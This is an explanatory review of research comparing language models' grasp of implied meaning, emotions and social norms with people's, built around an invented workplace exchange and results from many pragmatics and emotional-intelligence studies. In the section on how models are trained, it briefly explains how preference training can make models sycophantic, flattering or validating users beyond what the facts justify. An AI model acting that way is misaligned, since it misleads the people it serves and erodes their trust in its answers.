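# How Well Language Models Read Social and Emotional Context, Compared with People

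## What the gap is and how it is measured

Social and emotional context is the part of a conversation beyond the words: what a speaker means by them, how the speaker feels, what each party knows, and what the setting permits. People mostly take it into account without effort. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants, now take part in many conversations that depend on it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

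An invented case shows how much social context there is to take in. Ines proposes launching a product two weeks earlier than planned. Mark, who would have to do the testing, replies, "Fine, do it your way." This is literally consent, but "your way" implies that there was another way, presumably Mark's, and that he has dropped it without being persuaded. The short reply suggests irritation, or perhaps only tiredness, and Ines cannot be sure which. She also has to consider what Mark knows. If nobody told him that the client asked for the earlier date, he may think she is overruling him on a whim. The setting matters too, because she can ask him in private what is bothering him, but the same question in front of their manager might embarrass him. Her response could also affect things people care about, including Mark's standing, a fair division of the extra work, and the launch itself, since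 Mark may know of a fault that he has given up mentioning.

Her reply depends on all of this. "Great, thanks!" would probably make matters worse. A long apology would assume he is hurt, which he may not be. If she tells him about the client and asks what worries him about the testing, she allows for either reading of his mood.

Researchers study these abilities under separate names. Pragmatics is the study of how people convey and recover meaning beyond the literal words. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, such as Mark's disagreement. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, feelings and intentions to others and to use them in predicting or responding. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) includes in it the understanding that other people's mental states may differ from one's own, which Ines needs in order to see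 that Mark may not have heard about the client. Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels, as distinct from sharing the feeling or caring about it. Descriptive norms are what people expect others to do, and injunctive norms are what people think others should do. The two differ in many offices, where people expect curt messages but don't approve of them.

Value-sensitivity is noticing which of the things people care about are at stake in a situation, and letting that shape the response. Moral sensitivity is the part that consists of picking out the morally relevant features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate skill from weighing those features or reaching a verdict. The paper argues that existing tests rely too much on ready-made scenarios that already highlight what matters morally, which Mark's message does not do.

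Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a quarrel in either party's voice but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples, so that it learns to follow instructions and answer questions. In preference training, human or automated raters compare answers, and developers train the model to give the kind raters prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training rewards what raters like to read rather than what people tend to write. If raters like agreement, the model may learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or the situation justify.

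### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI lacks social understanding may mean that models misread situations. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without giving specifics, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the nine models tested labelled the junior's feeling as grievance, while the answer key listed aversion or dissatisfaction. These models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt, and a reply based on that reading would console someone who wanted an answer.

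Another criticism is that models read a situation correctly but fail to act on that reading. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play characters in social scenes. Each model wrote out what its character made of the others' mental states, then spoke or acted in character. Human annotators compared the results in pairs and had to explain their votes. Six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned behaviour, such as whether the character calmed a conflict or brought a matter to completion, and negative comments far outnumbered positive ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is acting, not understanding. This conclusion is a little hasty, because annotators may simply have more to say about what a character does than about what it infers, and the paper itself treats a theme's frequency as a sign of attention as well as of failure. But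 others have also found that models can recognise a mental state without using it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe this as the difference between literal and functional theory of mind, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as the "knowing-doing gap".

A model could also give good replies but reach them differently from people. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on a paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. In the account of the paper by UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to test because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language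 Models* (2026), this is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

If a single message to Mark is good, how the model arrived at it hardly matters. It matters more when a situation resembles nothing in the training data, because success on familiar cases is then weak evidence that the model will succeed on the new one. For this reason, May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. The contrast with people is imperfect, because they also console one another with stock phrases and are sometimes right for bad reasons.

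*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems from human-like ones. A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task. A human-like system shows similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar range of answers. A model can be either without being the other. "Human-like" here describes only behaviour, so a model could reproduce people's errors and uncertainty through very different internal processes.

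### How researchers test for it

Any test of these abilities raises the question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Researchers use three main kinds of test, and each can fail for a different reason.

The least expensive method is a set of questions with an answer key. The model reads a short story, picks an option, and gets a mark if it matches the key. These tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but the key is often a problem. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people 30 items from each of nine well-known tests, covering areas including irony, moral permissibility, social situations and theory of mind. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of telling supportive from unsupportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.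 The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since participants moved sliders instead of choosing between options as in the original tests. Even so, a model with a near-perfect score on that test would have matched the test's designers and not the public. The same doubt could apply to the example of the junior colleague above, where "grievance" is not an absurd answer.

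A model can also answer correctly with little understanding of the situation. Song and colleagues review studies in which small changes of wording drastically lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks, and they describe newer models as still brittle under simple changes, even though those models solve many of the standard tests. Models may have been trained on the published questions and commentary on them. A list of options also shows that there is something to notice, a hint that Mark's message doesn't provide.

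Many social questions have no single correct answer, so it is better to compare models' answers with the whole spread of human answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had the models predict each person's answers, for 10,000 predictions across twelve countries. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The ratio is 1 if a model's answers vary as much as people's do and 0 if the model always gives the same answer. A ratio below 1 is called under-dispersion, meaning that the model's answers vary less than people's answers to the same question.

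The ratio for one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 1.22, so its answers varied somewhat too much. After instruction tuning, the ratio was 0.59, and accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. Preference training restored only a little of the variation. The most accurate model in the study, which Ziaei had fine-tuned on the survey, predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this lack of variation. Always predicting the most common answer to each question scores 52.6%, the same as GPT-4o, without using any information about individual respondents.

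Studies report this shortfall in different units, which can mislead. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had about a quarter of the human variance on two survey items. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so this is about half the human standard deviation, close to Ziaei's 0.50. A conventional statistical predictor using the same six facts about each person also narrowed the spread of answers, though much less. Any predictor that guesses cautiously from so little information will narrow the spread somewhat.

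Comparing spreads also doesn't show whether a model can predict who thinks what, since a model that picked real human answers at random would have a perfect ratio. And a good match on survey questions doesn't establish that a model can handle Mark.

Ratings of live replies come closest to that. People read a model's reply, or hold a whole conversation with it, and then judge it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 participants rated human and model replies to people seeking support, without knowing which were which. In *SENSE-7* (2025), users rated their own conversations with a model. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns. One poor turn was associated with a clearly lower score for the whole conversation, a pattern that ratings of single replies cannot show.

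It is harder to establish what raters respond to. Users in *SENSE-7* scored seven dimensions of empathy, and the scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one. That average had a correlation of 0.66 with whether users had found the interaction positive, so people may rate a pleasant conversation as an empathic one. They also respond to whether advice is labelled as human or AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), advice by human writers received an average quality rating of 3.67 under a human label and 3.28 under an AI label.

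Many rating studies include no human writers. *Social Arena* uses paid annotators because model judges' ratings still differ from people's, but it ranks the models only against one another. Its ranking therefore doesn't show whether the top model is better or worse at these scenes than an ordinary person.

Different kinds of test can also rank the same models differently, so which model has more emotional intelligence can depend on what the term covers. On Lv and colleagues' emotion questions, which have an answer key, GPT-5 scored 63% in Chinese and 54% in English, while Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 52% and 47%. In the ratings of open-ended emotional dialogue, Kimi K2 ranked second of nine models in Chinese and first in English, while GPT-5 ranked ninth and eighth.

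### As which people do?

A human baseline is the set of human scores or ratings that researchers compare a model against. "As well as people" can refer to very different standards: a typical individual, the average of a group's answers, or an expert such as a counsellor or mediator.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 estimated how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average human ratings, which is a strong result. But averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a model that tries to predict the average can do so better than nearly every individual. People who answer from personal conviction will depart from the average wherever they disagree with it, and that isn't an error. Suppose that 60 of 100 colleagues would take Mark to be angry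 and 40 would take him to be tired. A model that always answers "angry" makes the best single guess, but its answers are under-dispersed because they leave out the possibility that he is tired, which Ines needs to keep in mind.

Who counts as a typical person depends on whom researchers recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns against the idea of a standard human capability and recommends profiles of separate abilities instead. A sample that includes people of all ages and states of health makes "human-level" easier for a model to reach, while educated students may score above the world average on one ability and below it on another. None of these samples would be a suitable standard for a crisis counsellor.

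Results depend on which models were tested as much as on which people were. Lv and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the model-written replies in the study of templatic empathy came from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As of December 2026, many of the models in this literature are one or two generations old, and some are older. Their failures are poor evidence of what current models cannot do. Their successes may not carry over either, because each new model goes through its own fine-tuning and preference training.

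## Working out what a speaker means but does not say

When Mark replies "Fine, do it your way," Ines has to infer that he disagrees. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners make such inferences. He proposed that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to, which means following four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually assume the speaker is still cooperating and look for a meaning that would make the remark reasonable.

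*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) includes a test item in which Betsy has been to a talent show where a mutual friend, Alex, performed. You ask her, "How was Alex's performance?" and she answers, "Alex sang a song." You wanted her opinion, and she must have one because she was there. If it were favourable, she would have little reason to withhold it. She probably found the performance dull and would rather not say so. This is the correct answer in the key, and the literal option, that Alex sang a song, counts as wrong.

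Other odd answers lead to other inferences. If Betsy says that Alex produced "a series of sounds corresponding roughly to the score of an aria", the laborious wording suggests that the singing was bad. If she says that Danny's performance was excellent, she probably doesn't want to talk about Alex's. These inferences aren't certain. Betsy could cancel them, as linguists put it, by adding that Alex's song was wonderful, and you wouldn't accuse her of contradicting herself.

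### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model puts Grice's reasoning into mathematical form. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

Suppose a colleague tells you that "some" of the tests passed. Either all of them passed or only some did, and you thought these equally likely before your colleague spoke. Your colleague could have said "some" or "all" with equal effort. Strictly speaking, "some" is true in both cases, because if all the tests passed then some did.

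The literal listener takes words at face value and divides belief evenly among the situations in which they are true. This listener is certain that all the tests passed after hearing "all", but gives each of the two situations a 50% probability after hearing "some".

The speaker chooses words for their effect on the literal listener. In situation *s*, the probability of choosing utterance *u* is proportional to

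exp(α × [log L(*s* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

where L(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the literal listener gives to the true situation after hearing *u*. The softmax parameter α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the more useful utterance. With α at 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker simply chooses in proportion to L. If all the tests passed, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so the speaker says "some" with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or one time in three. If only some passed, "all" is false and scores 0, so the speaker always says "some".

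The pragmatic listener infers what a speaker means from how the speaker tends to choose words. For example, a speaker might always say "some" when only some tests passed, and say it a third of the time when all of them passed. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, then after hearing "some", the probability that only some tests passed is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

Your belief that only some of the tests passed has risen from 50% to 75% solely because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't. A stricter speaker strengthens the inference, raising the figure to 83% when α is 2. Prior beliefs can offset it. If you had first thought it three times as likely that all the tests passed as that only some did, you would end at 50%. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener can therefore draw an inference against a situation and still think that situation quite likely.

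The speaker's rule favours true, informative and economical utterances, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic version assumes that the speaker's only goal is to inform, though later versions add goals such as kindness and self-presentation. A greater practical difficulty is that the model needs a list of what the speaker might have said instead. The list is short for "some", but Mark could have said "Good idea," "I'd need another week," or many other things, and researchers have usually had to write such lists by hand.

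### Irony, indirect requests, metaphor and deceit

Two tests from 2023 have shaped much of the later work on language models. Ruis and colleagues built Ludwig, in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly and the model decides whether the answer means yes or no. Hu and colleagues used PragMega, a set of multiple-choice questions about several kinds of non-literal remark. According to the summary of early findings in *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), large models could score highly and made some of the same errors as people. Models tuned to follow instructions did better than their base models.

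In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested six models on 520 PragMega problems of five kinds. They asked each model either to give only an answer or to reason step by step first. In other runs, they added a summary of Grice's theory or a single line telling the model to think in line with it. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

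| Kind of remark | Example | Answer only | Step by step | Summary of Grice | Grice in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | A boy who has just switched off the TV tells his mother he was reading | 97% | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| Indirect request | A woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband if he is going out | 93% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Metaphor | Investors are squirrels collecting nuts | 88% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
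| Irony | A father whose children are fighting remarks how pleasant it is | 69% | 86% | 92% | 90% |
| Broken maxim | Jane, asked about the man she was with, praises the latte | 76% | 78% | 89% | 83% |

GPT-4o already handled deceit and indirect requests well. It was weaker on irony and broken maxims, where the words alone give a misleading or useless answer. The summary of Grice raised its irony score to the human level and its overall score from 84% to 94%, above the human score. A summary of relevance theory, a later account in which listeners weigh what they gain from an interpretation against the effort it takes, raised the overall score to 93.5%.

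Results differed for smaller models. With the summary of Grice, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 78% to 90% on indirect requests and from 40% to 55% on irony, but fell from 82% to 72% on deceit.

Differences of a few points mean little here, because the 520 problems probably repeat a much smaller number of scenarios with the options in a different order. Sato and colleagues count 95 broken-maxim problems, while Tsvilodub and colleagues, who also use the broken-maxim questions, count 20 scenarios.

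### Did the models already know?

A one-line reminder can't teach a model much about irony. If it raises the score, the model may already have had the knowledge without applying it, or the reminder may give away part of the answer.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement on irony came from step-by-step reasoning, which raised its score from 69% to 86%. Mentioning Grice's theory added four points. Sato and colleagues also tried theories unrelated to the task. Telling GPT-4o to think in line with graph theory gave an overall score of 84%, the same as asking for the answer alone. But naming an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" gave 90.0%, against 90.2% for naming Grice's. Perhaps the word "pragmatic" was enough to suggest that the remark wasn't literal. The content of a theory does seem to matter when the prompt spells it out. Describing the invented theory, which treats any remark made within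 50 centimetres as a command, lowered the score to 87%, while the full summary of Grice's theory raised it to 94%.

The summary states that when a speaker's words conflict with the maxims, the speaker must mean something more or different, though it doesn't point to a particular option. Sato and colleagues chose the five kinds of remark because they carry non-literal meanings. A model would therefore improve on this set simply by choosing literal options less often, so a fair test also needs remarks that are meant literally.

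Tsvilodub and colleagues include sincere remarks in their test. In one version of their talent-show item, Betsy says that Alex performed really well, and she means it. They compared a single prompt with a procedure in which a model checks which conversational maxims the speaker has broken, proposes several interpretations and then matches these to the answer options. The procedure improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B but not of GPT-4o. On average it beat the single prompt even when the researchers left out the maxims or replaced them with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer "is relevant to building a house". The real maxims worked best, though by a small margin. The models may have benefited mainly from proposing several interpretations, and much less from identifying the broken maxim. GPT-3.5-turbo was poor at identifying it and marked almost every maxim as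 broken, while people were more reluctant to do so.

Training experiments give better evidence that the knowledge is already in the model. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B write its own practice questions about implied meaning and discard the weaker half, which left 3,000. They then told the model to answer each question by comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead, which is the comparison the Rational Speech Act model is based on. The researchers removed this instruction and trained the model on its own successful answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct interpretations. The training used no human labels and no answers from a stronger model.

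| Test | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ludwig | 82.7% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

MetoQA tests metonymy, as when someone says "the White House" and means the people who work there. Training raised the model's scores on the three tests by an average of 5.5 points. Without the comparison of alternatives, the same training raised them by 3.0 points, so practice accounts for over half of the improvement. The model learned from its own output, so it must have been able to produce most of these interpretations beforehand. However, the researchers supplied the idea of comparing alternatives and the criteria for a good question.

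Very small models seem to have more to learn. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models of one to two billion parameters on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. One version learned only the correct labels. Another also learned short explanations, which the larger GPT-4o-mini wrote after being given the correct answers. If an answer said that an area of New York "never sleeps", the explanation would be that constant activity implies crowds. Gemma 2 2B's average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 82 with labels alone and 93 with explanations, matching a Llama 3.1 model 35 times its size that had not had this training. The explanations also helped on other kinds of pragmatic question that Gemma had not trained on, where training on labels alone made it slightly worse.

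In 29% of its errors, Gemma gave a correct explanation followed by the wrong answer. Sarcasm, metaphor and exaggeration also remained difficult.

Larger models, then, mostly had the knowledge, and a prompt or some practice got them to use it. But the prompt also removed the need to notice that something might be implied, which listeners normally have to do on their own.

### Reading too much into a remark

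Park and colleagues found that many of Qwen3's errors on PragMega were overly literal readings. Training halved these from 30 to 15, but it did not similarly reduce the opposite error, inferring meanings that the context did not support.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) found the same weakness by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father sternly asks a daughter who is playing a video game, but closer to a confession when a panicked student asks classmates. The model reads one situation and chooses among five meanings, most of which would fit the question in other situations.

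In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn down the volume. People took the request literally. The model gave too much weight to the sheepish expression and chose an apology for ignoring the child's love of music.

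People averaged 88% on the 400 hardest items. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Asking the models to explain their choice before answering made little difference to most of them. The models' errors are more informative than the 21-point gap between o3 and people, which is partly a product of how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which practically guarantees a human average of 80% or more, and they selected the hard ones partly because models and people disagreed about them.

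### Ordinary conversation

Most test items are neat exchanges written by researchers or models. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) compared such exchanges with real ones in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*. Their 271 items consist of 144 short written dialogues, 31 passages from the *Wall Street Journal* and 96 remarks from recorded conversations. Of the recorded remarks, 46 involve "some" and "all", and 50 have implications that depend on the conversation.

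Each item also includes a follow-up remark that cancels the implied meaning. In one, Bo asks Aya whether she needs help, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo should infer that he could buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now, which should make Bo less sure. The researchers measured whether a model rated the implied statement more likely true than false, and whether it gave the statement a lower probability after the cancellation.

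The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people in interpreting "some" and "all" and on the newspaper passages. On the 50 implications from real conversation, models did little or no better than guessing. They were also worse than people at revising beliefs when the material was natural. These results are more recent than most in this field, and they concern the kind of talk that matters most to Ines.

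These results don't settle the question. In one of the natural items, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," and the implied statement is that they play golf near their home. A careful reader might well decline to infer that from the sentence alone. People also rated likelihood on a seven-point scale, while the models chose between true and false, which gave the models less room to express uncertainty.

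The models' successes also need careful interpretation. In many cases the models picked the right statement without seeing the context or the remark, presumably because it was the more plausible thing to believe. This is a legitimate way to reach an answer, since the Rational Speech Act model uses prior beliefs too. But a model that relies on them will go wrong when a speaker means something unusual, and it can be right about Cai's drinks without understanding what Aya meant.

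When the answer is a point on a scale, a model can't as easily succeed by picking the more plausible option. *On the Same Wavelength?* adapts a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from messy food (0) to clean food (100), one player gave the clue "Big Mac" for 20, and the average human guess was 25.2. The study recruited 708 people and collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues. The largest models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. However, the models' guesses varied less than people's, the same under-dispersion that Ziaei found in survey answers.

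Adding Rational Speech Act calculations did not significantly improve the models' accuracy when interpreting clues as listeners, but it did help when they were giving clues. The reason may be that large models already interpret clues well but don't reliably work out how a listener will understand the clues they give.

### Noticing without a hint

Test-takers can infer from a list of options that something is implied, and even an open question such as "What did Betsy mean?" gives them reason to think she meant more than she said. In ordinary conversation, listeners have to notice this without a question to prompt them.

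For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that a person might send to a chatbot. Some imply a question, some imply a request for guidance, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment," and the rest mainly express a feeling, such as relief. In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the messages into these three kinds. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing. People often disagreed with each other. On the median message, 72% chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o probably sided with the majority more often than a typical participant did.

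In the second experiment, models replied to the same messages, either without guidance or with a brief description of the kind of intent behind the message. The 84 participants rated single replies from 1 to 5 without seeing the alternative. Guided replies scored higher for relevance and quality. For messages that expressed a feeling, the difference was 0.36 points in relevance and 0.33 in quality. For implied questions, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

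In a third experiment, 29 people compared pairs of replies side by side and chose the guided reply 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where ratings had already differed by more than two points, so the figure does not estimate how often users would prefer guided replies in general.

The guidance gave the models what a listener normally has to infer, so the gain in the second experiment roughly measures how much they missed without it. By that measure, they missed a modest amount. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were already old at the time, and the messages were fairly easy to interpret. Someone who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" to a chatbot almost certainly wants help starting it. Mark's reply is harder to interpret because he would also write "Fine" if everything were fine.

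## Recognising what people feel

Ines can be fairly sure that Mark disagrees with her without knowing whether he is angry, hurt or just tired. Psychologists have long tested how well people recognise such feelings, and language models score well above the average person on these tests. Models do less well when a speaker hides the feeling, but the main study of this has no human scores for comparison.

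### What emotional intelligence tests measure

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five established emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

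In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates an event. Under this theory, the answer should be relief because something unpleasant has ended.

Only two of the five tests ask what somebody feels. The other three ask what to do about a feeling.

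| Test | Question | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding | What does this person most likely feel? | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Blended emotions | Which two emotions is this person feeling? | Known cues for each emotion, such as a racing heart | 85% | 67% |
| Emotion management | Which action would help this person most? | Experts | 78% | 52% |
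| Regulation at work | What would you think in this situation? | Research on coping | 86% | 56% |
| Management at work | What would you do about a colleague's or client's emotion? | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

The models outscored people by 18 points on the two tests of recognising emotion and by 26 to 30 points on the others. Part of the larger lead may come from the workplace tests, which ask people what they would think or do but mark the answers against what theory recommends. Someone who admits that he would brood over an unfair boss loses marks even if he knows that brooding won't help, whereas a model has no experience of working life to report.

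The human average also depends on who takes the tests. Most of the original samples consisted of university students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 people in the United States and Britain, the average score was 62%. This reduces the models' lead from 25 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, because the full item lists of three tests are publicly available. But they also led by 30 points on the workplace regulation test, whose items are protected by copyright. ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests with answer keys. People found these about as hard as the originals overall, and raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original one. But people scored 93% on the new emotion management test, which was too easy, and only 47% on the new test of blended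 emotions. On several blended-emotion items, hardly anyone chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct, so either the items were very hard or the key was wrong.

A high score on these tests shows that a model knows how emotions usually arise and what psychologists recommend doing about them, which is a large part of cognitive empathy. But Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can ask him how he felt. The correct answer is therefore the typical reaction, and the story supplies the facts needed to infer it. Ines, by contrast, has to judge how one particular colleague feels from only six words.

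### Feelings that people hide

Lv and colleagues built a test called FACET. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and 300 of them have an answer key. Some of these 300 describe a feeling fairly openly. In one, a newcomer to a big city says that colleagues stop talking when they see him coming, and that he will always be an outsider. The keyed answer is loneliness. In others, the speaker conceals the feeling. In one of these, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his messages to an ex-girlfriend, and he denies it. She remarks that he and the ex-girlfriend are chatting so happily and asks whether she should leave them to it. The keyed answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

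For both kinds, the model chooses from a list of 62 emotions. All nine models did worse on the hidden feelings in both languages. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Chinese, apparent | Chinese, hidden | English, apparent | English, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.94% | 57.60% | 60.28% | 31.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.32% | 57.23% | 59.72% | 38.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.95% | 48.16% | 57.22% | 33.33% |
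| Kimi K2 | 60.28% | 38.34% | 47.50% | 23.33% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 53.62% | 49.54% | 46.94% | 30.83% |

These scores are lower than the 81% above, but the scoring is much stricter. The list treats annoyance, irritability, aversion and dissatisfaction as four different emotions, and a near miss gets no credit. About a third of the items require an exact combination of emotions. The drop from apparent to hidden feelings is more informative than the scores themselves, because the same list and rules apply to both.

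Lv and colleagues report no human test-takers, so the drop can't show that models are worse than people at reading hidden feelings. People would probably also find Mary harder to read than the lonely newcomer. They might also disagree with the experts who wrote the answer key, as Ying and colleagues found on other social tests. To settle this, researchers would need to give ordinary readers the same items and 62 labels. The larger drop in English is also hard to interpret because, although Lv and colleagues checked the translations, they had chosen the labels partly for their relevance to how people express emotion in Chinese.

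The junior colleague who asks "So do you have any specific suggestions?" comes from this part of the test. Lv and colleagues suggest that models mistake his resistance for hurt because people often express hurt in words, whereas resistance tends to show only in how someone handles rank and politeness. This is plausible and would also apply to Mark. But the models' usual answer, "grievance", means a complaint in English, which isn't far from the dissatisfaction in the answer key.

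Some of the other answer keys are debatable. In one item, a bride asks the best man, the day before the wedding, whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom. He has seen the groom being promiscuous but doesn't know what the couple have agreed. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the ceremony if she still has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many sensible people would choose it.

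The models differed most in judging how serious a crisis was. They read case descriptions and assigned one of five levels, from passive suicidal thoughts to an attempt or preparation for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the expected level in 77% of the Chinese cases, GPT-5 in 73% and GLM-4.5 in 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signs conflicted. For example, several models gave an elevated rating when a user complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

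An accuracy score penalises overestimates and underestimates of suicide risk equally. Missing a real emergency is far worse than raising a needless alarm, though a needless alarm can drive away someone who only wanted to complain about work. The scale also has no level for people without suicidal thoughts, so even its lowest rating would overstate the danger to an employee who is only stressed.

### Reading a feeling and answering it

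In the rest of FACET, models reply to a person who describes a problem, and a judge compares the replies in pairs. Lv and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, a method from chess in which a win raises a player's rating more when the opponent is stronger. Their version also gives more weight to decisive wins.

GPT-5 had the second-best average in both languages on the items with an answer key, but it ranked at or near the bottom in dialogue, with ratings of 825 in Chinese and 949 in English. Doubao 1.6 came first in Chinese dialogue with a rating of 1,252, although it was sixth on the Chinese items with an answer key. Excluding draws, GPT-5 won 11.5% of its dialogue contests against Kimi K2 in Chinese and 1.4% in English.

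One conversation shows what the judge disliked. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. She mentioned that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply identified this contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between scores on the items with an answer key and the dialogue ratings is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship, so a good recognition score can't be used to predict how well a model will do in this kind of conversation.

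GPT-5's overall rating doesn't show how widely its skills varied. In English, it ranked second at helping users manage their emotions, behind Kimi K2, but last at matching the user's tone and at sounding natural. It seems to have given useful advice in a way that didn't suit the occasion.

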